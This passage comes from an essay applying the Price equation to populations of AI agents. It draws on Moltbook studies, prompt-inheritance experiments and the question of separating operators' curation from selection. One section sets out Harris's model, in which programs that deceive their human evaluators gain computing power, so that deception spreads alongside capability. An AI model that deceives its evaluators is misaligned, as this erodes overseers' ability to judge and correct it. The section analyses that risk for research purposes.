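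| Influence of other agents | How similar an agent's posts were to a post it commented on, for 20 posts before and after the comment | About zero on average, much as for random posts from the same day |

The tests of votes and influence gave the same result when Li and colleagues compared word sequences instead of embeddings. Agents were also as likely to move away from the forum's average content as toward it. The researchers conclude that agents have "profound inertia" and that what they write depends on their model or initial prompt rather than on social contact.

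If this were true of every trait, c would be small and analysts could safely use measured scores. But the study covers less than two weeks, and an agent needs 40 posts to fill the windows before and after a comment, while the average author had written about 7.5. Embeddings mostly capture a post's topic, and an agent could start sharing its findings without changing topic. An average of zero could also result from some agents moving toward a post and others moving away. These changes would still distort the selection term if they covaried with fitness.

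Feng and colleagues found more change in their month of Moltbook data. They compared posts by 9,214 agents with written personas before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71% of the agents wrote posts less similar to their personas, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Success may have changed a trait here, but similarity to the persona also declined over agents' first week on the forum, so the proper comparison would be with the change around a randomly chosen post.

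A surge in posts about minting tokens may explain part of the difference between the two studies. These posts made up 57% of Feng and colleagues' data, and agents published more than 356,000 such posts on February 9 alone. Li and colleagues' data ended on February 8, and they had removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times. An agent that started posting about minting after its own most popular post would seem to have drifted from its persona.

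Neither study controlled the agents' files. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) did in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, where they ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Agents that differed only in their personality file, SOUL.md, averaged from 9 to 261 words per post or comment. Four others had the default personality but different rules about autonomy and memory, and two of them lost their memory after every session. These four averaged 66 to 93 words.

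If copies start with the personality file but no memory, the file contributes to a and the memory to c, so the inherited part seems much larger for this trait. But the researchers had written one of the personalities to speak rarely, which guaranteed a wide range. Memory had no consistent effect on how many communities an agent joined. Among the cautious agents, the one without memory posted in 11 communities and the one with memory in 4. Among the more autonomous agents, the one without memory posted in 5 and the one with memory in 8. With one agent in each condition, chance could account for either difference.

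### When the whole inheritance is in the prompt

A blank context removes too much if agents pass on their traits through prompts. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early example, in which agents play the Donor Game. In each round, a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Before deciding, the donor learns what share the recipient gave in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner gave before that. Twelve agents play twelve rounds, and the six with the most resources survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and write their own. Each run lasts ten generations, and all agents in a run use the same model.

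Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, all since superseded. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average resources declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and there was no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Without their strategies, the twelve agents in a run would be identical, so every agent would have the same a and the selection term would be zero in every generation. The analyst therefore has to treat the strategy as inherited and blank out only what agents don't pass on, such as the history of the current game.

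Each new agent reads the strategies of all six survivors, so a natural choice is to count it as one-sixth of a descendant of each. A survivor then has a fitness of 2 (itself plus six sixths), a discarded agent has a fitness of 0, and the mean is 1. The selection term is the survivors' average donation minus the average for all twelve agents. If survivors gave 55% of their resources and discarded agents gave 45%, the selection term would be +5 percentage points. If the new agents then gave 59% and the survivors still gave 55%, the new average would be 57%, and the transmission term would be +2 points.

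The published results suggest that selection and transmission both mattered. In the best run with Claude, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best run with GPT-4o. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this possible effect a mutation bias, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. They could not confirm it because most strategies respond to what partners have given. A new agent may therefore give more because it meets more generous partners. They suggest comparing new strategies against a fixed population, which would be a kind of blank-context test.

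*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by adding a neutral condition, without selection. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions given at the start of every task. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. In the neutral condition, they replaced two random agents per round with new ones that had rewritten versions of random agents' prompts. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, so in-context adaptation could not carry over from one round to the next.

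Accuracy began at about 37% in all three conditions. After 25 rounds, it was 94% in the market that fined wrong answers, 10% in the market that charged for tokens and 67% in the neutral condition. The neutral rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt may improve accuracy without any selection. The researchers recorded every new agent's parent, so an analyst could calculate the transmission term directly by comparing each new agent with its parent. Subtracting the neutral rise of 29 points from the 57 points gained in the market that fined wrong answers would not isolate the effect of selection, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so involved much less rewriting than the neutral condition.

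### Inheritance through memory files

Deployed agents often fall between these cases, because their copies inherit weights, startup files and perhaps some saved memory. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether memory can preserve a behaviour after its original cause is gone. The agent began with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be decisive and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memories.

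Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks. The score was 2.0 with the original instructions, 7.0 with the new ones and 5.4 after the original instructions returned, so 68% of the change remained. In a larger test with two other models, answers also stayed far from the original ones, but the memory in that test consisted of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to decisiveness. Part of the effect may therefore come from having any extra text in the prompt.

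A memory file's effect also depends on the model that reads it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a package of lessons that raised the score of the model it was developed on by 23.3 points on a retail customer service test. The same package raised Claude Opus 5's score by 15.6 points. A similar package raised Opus 5's score by only one point on a similar airline test, where the model already scored close to 90.

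Some of an agent's habits never get into its notes. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on how to control a robot, and reading them more than doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate. But GPT-6 Astra left out of the notes that it always closed the gripper fully on an object before lifting it, so other models didn't pick up the habit.

### Measuring each part, step by step

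The analyst should begin by scoring every agent at creation, with a blank context and a fixed set of test tasks. To measure sharing, the analyst could design each task to give the agent a finding that a teammate needs, then record whether the agent posts it. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a sharing rate near 50% is five percentage points. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on frozen copies of its agents, so the tests did not affect the running agents' memories. In the eight-agent log, scoring at creation recovers the original scores of 1 and 0, and therefore the original terms of ±0.075.

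Blank-context scores can't show whether the test tasks resemble the agent's real work, and they will miss a habit that appears only among real teammates. They also don't show that behavior that comes from context has no effect on fitness. In the log, agents leave more copies if their teammates share, and a teammate that learned to share last week may help them as much as one that always shared.

In daily use, team A's non-sharer and team B's sharer both share half the time, so their files seem to make no difference. To test this, the analyst can next swap the agents' contexts, running each agent's files with the messages the other has received.

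| | With team A's messages | With team B's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Files of team A's non-sharer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Files of team B's sharer | 1 | 0.5 |

The sharer's files raise the sharing rate by 0.5 whichever team's messages the agent reads, and team A's messages raise it by 0.5 whichever files the agent has. With blank contexts, however, the sharer's files raised the rate by 1. The files make less difference when the agent reads messages because a sharing rate can't go above 1 or below 0. Team A's messages can't make the sharer share more than it already does, and team B's can't make the non-sharer share less. The equation z = a + c still holds, because c is whatever remains after subtracting a from z. But a context may affect one agent differently from another.

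Alisch and colleagues made similar swaps in a simulated society of fifty agents that had fixed personas and wrote their own memories. Across twenty pairs of agents, giving one agent either the other's persona or its memory moved the recipient's personality test results about 60% of the way to the donor's. The two effects seem to overlap because they total about 120%, although distances measured across 105 metrics, as these were, don't have to add up to 100%. Some overlap is likely because an agent's persona influences what it writes in its memory, and a swap can't determine how much of the memory's effect comes from that influence. All twenty pairs included the same agent, which had an authoritarian persona, so other agents might give different proportions.

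Any added text can change an agent's answers, so as a control for the swaps, the analyst should also test each agent with unrelated messages of about the same length and style.

The log should record each memory file as a separate inherited item, with every version of the file, the agent that wrote each entry and the copies that received the file. The analyst can then divide the trait into three parts, z = a + m + c, where a is the score with a blank context, m is the change when the saved memory is added, and c is the further change in daily use. If an agent shares in 20% of tasks with a blank context, 50% with its memory file and 60% in daily use, then a is 0.2, m is 0.3 and c is 0.1. Its copies inherit a tendency of 0.5 if they receive the file and only 0.2 if they don't. If other agents wrote some of the entries, those agents count as additional ancestors.

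These records show which copies received an entry but not whether it influenced them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) separates three points at which information can be lost: when the old model writes the memory, when the agent retrieves it, and when the new model reads it. The analyst therefore has to measure m again after an upgrade, even if the memory file hasn't changed.

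Finally, the analyst should repeat the blank-context scoring at the next census, with the same tasks and settings. The difference between a copy's score and its original's score is Δa. Tallam points out that restoring an agent's instructions and clearing its memory gives the model exactly the same input as before. If the weights are also the same, the scores should differ only by random variation. A larger difference means something else has changed, for example because the provider updated the model or an operator edited the prompts.

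Repeated scoring can't show that an inherited tendency caused the difference in fitness, because agents with high values of *a* may also have had easier tasks. To rule this out, the operator would have to assign tasks at random.

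## Separating developers' decisions from selection

Operators rarely assign tasks at random. They decide which agents to copy and retire, which model answers requests by default and what each model costs, and developers decide what the next model trains on. Curation here means all such decisions. A log mixes the effects of curation with everything else that affects how many copies an agent leaves. Analysts could take either of two defensible views of how to handle this.

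### Breeding or confounding

On one view, curation is selection by a breeder. Tame foxes had more offspring on Belyaev's farm because he chose them, and biologists would not subtract his choices before measuring selection on tameness. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which people pick parents for traits they want, such as docility. They accept that domestication meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent planners. In the Price equation, however, the selection term is positive if sharers leave more copies, whether or not an operator planned it.

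On the other view, curation is a confounder, a factor associated with both the trait and fitness that makes one appear to affect the other. The framework that Boudry and Friederich take from Godfrey-Smith offers some support for this view. One of its dimensions is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident. An agent that multiplies because its operator happened to sign a large contract is near the accidental end.

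Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Nearly all existing logs come from breeder scenarios. An analyst should include the breeder's choices when describing what happened in one of these scenarios, but has to remove them when using the same log to predict an ecosystem scenario, where no breeder will be making those choices.

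### One contract and three questions

Suppose that in the eight-agent log, the operator made two of each team A agent's copies only to fulfill a contract to staff another company's help desk. The operator chose team A because it was free that week, so the choice had nothing to do with sharing. Without those eight copies, team A's sharers leave one copy each and its non-sharer leaves two, as in team B.

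| | All copies | Without the contract's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per sharer / non-sharer, team A | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Copies per sharer / non-sharer, team B | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Mean fitness | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sharing rate next month | 10/20 = 0.5 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| Price: between-group | +0.075 | −0.042 |
| Price: within-group | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| Contextual: group | +0.1 | 0 |
| Contextual: individual | −0.1 | −0.167 |

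Team A now averages 1.25 copies per agent and team B 1.75, so the covariance across teams is −0.0625, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives −0.042. The covariance within each team is still −0.1875, so the within-group term is larger in magnitude only because mean fitness is smaller.

The contextual regression changes even more. The equation w = 2 − z now fits all eight agents, so an agent's teammates have no effect on its copies. Earlier, the rule that each agent leaves one copy plus one for every sharing teammate also fitted perfectly, and that fit was the main evidence that the team label was good. Both explanations account for all twenty copies. With only two teams, we can't use the copy counts to distinguish a helpful team from a lucky one, and the record of the contract is the only evidence of which explanation is right.

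Whether to remove the contract's copies depends on what the analyst wants to know.

- **Did sharing become more common?** The contract's copies are running, so they count, and the answer is no change.
- **Does sharing help an agent get copied?** The contract's copies should go, because the operator would have launched them whatever team A's agents did. The sharing rate then falls by 0.167. But if the client had picked team A after reading its shared findings, the contract would be one of the ways in which sharing pays, and removing it would hide a real effect.
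- **Would sharing spread if nobody chose which agents to copy?** This log can't answer that. The operator launched all twenty copies, so removing every decision would leave no descendants at all.

An analyst who removes copies also assumes that the operator would have left the hardware idle. If the operator had instead given each of the eight agents one extra copy, sharers would have 8 of the 20 copies, and the sharing rate would fall to 0.4 rather than 0.333. The analyst has to state which alternative they assumed.

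### Where each decision enters the equation

Not all curation affects fitness. Some decisions change what descendants are like, and others change which agents count as a group.

| Decision | What it alters | What an analyst may mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a successor | Its ancestor's fitness, or the entrants' term if the log names no ancestor | Success of the ancestor's traits with users |
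| Retirement | Fitness, which falls to zero if there are no descendants | Loss of users |
| Default routing | Fitness measured by traffic | Users' preference |
| Pricing | Fitness measured by traffic or spending | Quality |
| Filters on training data | Fitness of outputs | Popularity of a way of writing |
| Fine-tuning and prompt edits | Transmission | Copying errors or in-context adaptation |
| Team design | Group membership | Cooperation that arose among the agents |

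Retirement dates that follow a model's age, as Anthropic's mostly do, belong in the second row, and the one-directional changes in families of fine-tuned models belong in the sixth.

Moltbook has examples of two of these effects, because its agents regularly fetch and follow an instruction file from the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) uses archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes and compares agents' behaviour before and after each one. Around March 1, the site rewrote the file and added the rule "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. If the trait is how often an agent posts, this edit acts through the transmission term, because each agent that keeps running is its own descendant and now posts less. An analyst who saw only the falling average might have concluded that selection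 was removing frequent posters.

An earlier edit, on February 14, banned cryptocurrency promotion in the forum's largest community. Such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but total posting also fell, so their share of the community's posts only went from 40.5% to 35.7%. If posts are the members and topic is the type, the relative fitness of these posts is 0.357/0.405, or 0.88. Most of the 83% fall therefore reflects a decline that also affected other posts, and treating it all as selection against cryptocurrency promotion would greatly overstate that selection.

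Team design can matter as much as any decision about copying. Suppose there is no contract, and each of the eight agents leaves one copy plus one more for each teammate that shares. The operator can arrange the same four sharers and four non-sharers into teams in three ways.

| Sharers in each team | Copies per sharer | Copies per non-sharer | Between-group | Within-group | Sharing rate next month |
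|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 or 1 | 4 or 2 | +0.075 | −0.075 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 1 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every row has the same agents, the same copying rule and a total of twenty copies, so whether sharing declines, holds steady or spreads depends entirely on who assigned the teams. The between-group term would reflect something about the agents if they had chosen their own teammates, but when an operator assigns the teams, it mostly reflects the operator's beliefs about which agents work well together.

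### Polite models with large advertising budgets

Confounding is hardest to notice when one developer's decisions affect both the trait and fitness. For example, a developer that trains its models to be polite may also market them well. Its models then gain users, and politeness spreads, even if users don't care about politeness.

Suppose two developers have four models each, all with equal traffic at the first census. Three of the first developer's models and one of the second's are polite. The first developer advertises heavily and triples the traffic of all its models, while traffic to the second developer's models stays the same. Mean fitness is 2, and the average of wz is (3 × 3 + 1)/8 = 1.25. The selection term is (1.25 − 2 × 0.5)/2 = +0.125, and the polite models' share of traffic rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

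A regression can show where this comes from. Let m be 1 for an advertised model and 0 for any other, and write w = α + βz + γm. Then

Cov(w, z) = β Var(z) + γ Cov(m, z)

In the example β is zero and γ is 2, so the whole covariance comes from the second term. Cov(m, z) is positive, at 0.125, because the advertised models are more often polite. If both developers had the same proportion of polite models, Cov(m, z) would be zero and the advertising would no longer distort the estimate.

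Comparing models from a single developer removes the problem without requiring a measure of advertising. In the Price equation, this means using developers as the groups. All four of the first developer's models tripled, so the covariance of politeness with fitness is zero among them, as it is among the second developer's models. The within-group term is therefore zero, and the between-group term is the whole +0.125.

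The within-developer comparison also has weaknesses. It removes any effect that a developer's models share, including real effects of the trait. If a few polite models gave the first developer a good reputation, which brought users to its blunt model too, politeness would have raised fitness but the comparison would miss it. Developers also favour some of their own models over others. If the first developer had advertised only its newest models, and those happened to be the politest, the confounding would reappear among that developer's models. A single developer may also have too few models to compare, as with the retired Claude models.

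### Judges that agents can deceive

Removing curation as noise can hide the most important selection in a population. In Harris's model, humans set each program's fitness by allocating computing power, and the programs determine transmission by designing their own successors.

In one version, a program has two separate features, its real capability c and its strategy for deceiving the people who evaluate it, d. Its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

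f = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

Successors inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program's chance of producing a locked copy is above some fixed minimum. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. Under these assumptions, Harris proves that average capability and average deception both approach the highest values that any reachable program contributes.

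The proof starts from the fact that locked copies preserve every success, so the population's mean fitness approaches the maximum that any program can reach. Because the two features vary independently, that maximum is the largest contribution from capability plus the largest from deception. The mean can approach this sum only if each part approaches its own maximum. Extra capability can't make up for too little deception, because capability's contribution can't exceed its maximum.

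Suppose capability contributes either 1 or 3 to a program's fitness and deception contributes either 0 or 1. The four possible programs have fitnesses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the population starts with equal numbers of each. If copying is exact, the deceptive programs' share rises from 50% to 60% after one generation. After ten generations, 95% of the population is both capable and deceptive. Deception spreads even though it contributes at most a third as much to fitness as high capability does.

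This complicates the comparison with domestication. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people need not favour selfish traits, since people can choose docile and obedient systems. In Harris's model, people get whatever their evaluations reward, and a program that only appears docile may score as well as one that is. Deception spreads by influencing people's decisions, so those decisions, unlike the help-desk contract, are part of how the trait affects fitness. An analyst who treated human evaluation as a confounder and removed it from the selection term would remove the whole effect.

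Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs could still exploit flaws in the task, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular. Automatic tests can still be unsafe, however. In Eicher's simulation, harmful beliefs survived because they scored well on an alignment test.

The result also depends on the assumption that evaluators never learn. If they caught deception often and cut off the programs responsible, f_D would be highest for an honest program and, by the same theorem, honesty would spread. Harris leaves out such reactions and any communication between programs. The model shows that deception will spread if evaluators reward it, but data are needed to determine whether they do so in practice.

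### How many people are behind Moltbook's agents?

Moltbook looks more like an ecosystem scenario than a company's fleet of agents does, because nobody assigns its agents to tasks. But people configure the agents, and early in the forum's history they could also write the posts. The security company Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database at the end of January 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that people could post as agents with a simple web request, and that 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

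Zerhoudi and colleagues later got a very different result. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, 99.99% of them with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. They counted only profiles with a linked X account, whereas Wiz counted every registration, and Wiz's researchers note that anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple loop. One account per agent is also poor evidence of one person per agent, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers.

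The number of people matters because 88 agents with the same owner and instructions, like copies of one model, are closer to one observation than to 88.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour using the timing of posts. Agents built with OpenClaw wake up on a schedule, and in Moltbook's first days the site's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while posts prompted by a person will come at irregular times. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 18 hours give about 1.5.

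Of 55,932 agents that posted or commented over fourteen days, 9,838 had at least five posts, enough for Li to classify them.

| Class | Coefficient of variation | Share of classifiable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1.0 | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1.0 | 54.8% |

Li had no list of agents known to be under human control, so Li needed another way to check the timing classes. The classes had no significant association with promotional language and other signs of human prompting in the posts, or with the characteristics of the owners' X accounts (the strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1). Li interprets this as evidence that timing, post content and owner accounts capture different aspects of human involvement, but it is just as consistent with the possibility that timing doesn't measure human involvement very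 well. Li also found that several clusters of near-identical spam came entirely from agents with irregular timing, which supports the classes.

The main remaining check was an outage. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

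The outage weakens this check because it makes regular agents look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with twenty such gaps and one gap of 44 hours while the site was down, has a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, so it counts as human-influenced. Li drops gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. Any agent that posted before the outage and resumed right after it would have this long gap in its record, which could account for much of the 87.7%. Li gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, and a 68-hour gap would raise the example agent's coefficient to 1.9.

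Another of Li's results suggests the opposite. In three-day windows, the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% just after the restart. Li says this happened because scheduled agents resumed before human operators did, but this explanation and the earlier one can't both be right.

Irregular timing isn't a reliable sign of a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of the forty-day dataset. By their measure, which includes comments, 99 were irregular, yet they acted in rapid bursts that only a program could produce. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The daily rhythm of activity is better evidence of human triggering. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that activity peaks during North American and European business hours.

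An agent that posts at regular intervals can also be following its owner's wishes closely. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they steered their agents with source material, general direction and constraints rather than directing each post. One user's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". Such an agent could post on a perfect schedule and be classed as autonomous even though a person chose the trait under study.

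A prompt for a single post affects the context part of a trait, while the configuration files affect the inherited part. Even an accurate timing test would detect only the influence of prompts.

Li's evidence of concentrated activity doesn't depend on the timing classes. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li collected from the forum's first period. Of the four accounts' comments with readable times, 99.8% were posted on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li suspects a single operator, but the comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, which may mean there were several operators or a script with many templates.

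After February 5, the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5%. An analyst who used comments as a fitness proxy would find very strong selection for those accounts' traits up to that date and against them afterwards. The most likely explanation is that somebody started a script and then stopped it.

### Designs that isolate curation

The simplest remedy is a decision log. For each launch, shutdown, routing change or edit, it should record the date, who or what made the decision, the agents affected and the reason. It should also record whether the decision-maker had seen the agents' trait scores. The operator should write down the reason at the time, because how well the agents did may influence a later explanation.

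If the log links every copy to a decision, the selection term splits exactly. Let w₁ be an agent's copies from one kind of decision and w₂ its copies from all others. Since w = w₁ + w₂,

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w₁, z) + Cov(w₂, z)

In the eight-agent log, the contract gave two copies to each member of team A and none to team B. The covariance between the contract's copies and sharing is 0.25, so these copies contribute 0.25/2.5 = +0.1 to the selection term, and all the other copies contribute −0.1. Both figures describe the actual population, whereas the −0.167 obtained by deleting the contract's copies depends on an assumption about what the operator would have done without the contract.

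Experiments are better than decision logs where they are possible, because we can't tell from a log whether an operator's stated reason was the real one. **Randomised routing** removes the advantage of being the default model. Suppose a polite model becomes a platform's default and its traffic triples, while a blunt rival's traffic stays the same. The platform then randomly assigns 1,000 new users to each model and lets them switch whenever they like. If each model has 600 of these users a month later, both have a fitness of 0.6, and the default setting probably explains the difference in ordinary traffic.

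Users must be free to switch models, because if the platform kept assigning every request at random, each model's share would stay fixed and no model could be fitter than another. Models also differ in much more than politeness, so randomly assigning users to different models can't isolate its effect. The platform could instead offer one model under two sets of instructions that differ only in politeness, and randomly assign each user to one of them.

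Operators who copy agents according to performance can do something similar by assigning tasks at random and fixing the copying rule in advance. Then nobody can increase a sharer's copies by choosing to give it easier work. A sharer can still gain copies if the rule rewards sharing, but the analyst can check this by reading the rule.

**Staggered retirements** help measure how much of a successor's growth comes from the removal of its predecessor. A developer could retire a model in January for half of its customers, chosen at random, and in March for the rest. Suppose that by the end of February the successor's traffic has tripled in the first group and grown by half in the second. The retirement then doubled the successor's growth factor, from 1.5 to 3. Only the factor of 1.5 reflects customers who switched while they could still use the old model. If the developer retires the model for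 everyone on the same day, there is no comparison group.

Outages and rule changes can serve as natural experiments when nobody will run a real experiment. The event should be unrelated to the trait, and the analyst should score agents using only data from before the event. Li's test would have been much stronger if the timing classes had been based on posts from before the outage, because the long gap could not then have affected the classes.

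The best events also leave some agents unaffected. Most of Moltbook's instruction changes applied to every agent at once, so anything else that happened that week could explain the result. On February 25, for example, a single update required agents to solve a puzzle before their posts became visible and relaxed the rules on following other agents. Spam nearly doubled, and comparing activity before and after the update cannot show which change was responsible.

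The effect of a cap introduced on February 8 is easier to isolate, because the cap applied only to agents in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that new agents' average number of actions on their first day fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96, while their posts hardly changed. But comments across the forum had already peaked, at 2.2 million in a single day, between February 4 and 6, so commenting might have fallen without the cap. Older agents were exempt, so the change in their commenting over the same dates can be used to estimate how much. If it fell by half, for example, new agents would have gone from 32.91 to about 16.5 actions without the cap, and only the further fall to 3.96 would be due to it.

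## Running the decomposition and judging the estimate

Once an analyst has settled on definitions and dealt with curation, computing the Price equation takes only a few lines of code, and most mistakes happen before or after that step.

### The order of work

1. Write the question in one sentence. "Did sharing spread in March because sharers left more copies?" asks for a description. "Does sharing make an agent leave more copies?" asks about an effect, and usually needs an experiment as well as a log.
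2. Write down the definitions of member, fitness, descent, group and trait, the census dates, and every rule for excluding data, before seeing any results. The analyst can debug the code on an older month.
3. Build two tables. The first has a row for every member at the first census, including those that left no descendants, with its group. The second has a row for every member at the second census, with its ancestor or a mark that it is an entrant. With one ancestor per descendant, a member's fitness is the number of rows in the second table that name it.
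4. Score the trait at both censuses with the same test, using blank-context scores if the question is about what copies inherit. At the second census, also rescore some saved outputs from the first. If their scores have moved, the scorer has changed.
5. Compute mean fitness, the selection term and its split by group, the transmission term and, if there are entrants, their term.
6. Compute the change in the mean trait directly from the two lists of scores, ignoring descent, and check that the terms add up to it.

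The second step matters because three fitness proxies, four group labels and two intervals let an analyst run 24 versions of the calculation. If each version had a 5% chance of giving an impressive result by luck, and the versions were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 71%. Versions based on the same log overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

The check in the last step catches missing rows and arithmetic errors, but not wrong links, groups or other definitions. If a broken script recorded all twenty copies in the eight-agent log as descendants of team B's only sharer, the selection term would be +0.5 and the transmission term −0.5, which still sum to the observed change of zero.

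Comparing the selection term with the measured change in the trait is more informative when the analyst works from samples. Soubki and colleagues used one set of a model's responses to estimate the selection term and other responses to measure the change, so poor sampling could have made the two disagree.

### The dispute over regression slopes

Matthijs van Veelen has criticized uses of the Price equation since 2005, and his current argument concerns β, the slope in β × Var(z). In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, he simulated 27,500 parents with trait scores from 0 to 1. A parent's expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of its score, so the true linear coefficient was 0 and the true quadratic coefficient was 1. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.984. A model that also included the squared score gave a linear coefficient of 0.040 and a quadratic coefficient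 of 0.944, both close to the true values. The Price equation balanced in both cases because it has a version for every statistical model that contains a constant and a linear term.

The slope of 0.984 depends on which parents were in the population. If their scores had been spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the same rule would have given a slope of about 0.5. Van Veelen regards such shifts as a sign that the model is wrong.

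With agents, a wrong model can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an agent's fitness is w = 1 + 4z − 4z², where z is its sharing rate, so agents that share half the time leave the most copies. The slope of w on z is +2 among agents with sharing rates spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and −2 among agents spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The selection term is correct for each population, but an analyst who took +2 to be the effect of sharing in general would wrongly expect selection to keep increasing sharing above a rate of 0.5.

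A yes-or-no trait avoids this problem in a simple regression, because a straight line can always pass through two averages, but the problem remains for the group variable in contextual analysis. In the eight-agent log, w = 1 − z + 4Z fits perfectly, but so does w = 1.75 − z + 4Z². For a team made up entirely of sharers, the first equation predicts 4 copies per agent and the second predicts 4.75. We can't tell from the log which is right, because it has only two teams.

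The evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Steven Frank have answered earlier versions of van Veelen's criticism. Gardner replied to the football comparison that the equation defines selection and doesn't predict change. Frank, in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that the equation is a tautology, but says that critics confuse an abstract theory with models of particular cases. He quotes Price, who meant his mathematics mainly for deriving general relations "rather than for numerical calculation". Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, adds that such a decomposition is purely descriptive until someone specifies what would stay fixed while something else changed. For an agent log, that could mean asking how many copies an agent would have left if it had stopped sharing and its teammates had carried on as before.

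The commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* points out that Van Veelen's method doesn't predict the outcome of selection either. He proves that Cov(w, z) is the same under every model he allows, so the selection term is still valid as a description, and so is Price's split by team, which needs no regression. His criticism applies when an analyst interprets a slope as the effect of a trait.

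The two positions suit different questions about a log. An analyst who follows Gardner and Frank can report the terms without choosing a statistical model, provided the conclusions only describe what happened. Predicting what will happen to sharers next month requires van Veelen's approach, in which the analyst uses ordinary statistical tests to compare straight-line fits with fits that include curves and interactions, and checks that the coefficients stay the same as the population changes. A good test is to forecast an interval that wasn't used in the fit, much as the value-dynamics experiments forecast whole runs from their first round.

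### Rules on Minecraft servers

The closest completed precedent is a study of human communities in the building game Minecraft. Players meet on servers, and the servers' administrators can install programs called plugins that enforce rules. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, queried 370,000 servers repeatedly between November 2014 and November 2016 and kept 14,859 for analysis.

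Each server counted as one member of the population. Its trait was the share of its plugins in one of four categories: administration, information, communication or economy. Its fitness was the growth in its share of all active players. The population average was weighted by players, so it measured how many people played under each kind of rule.

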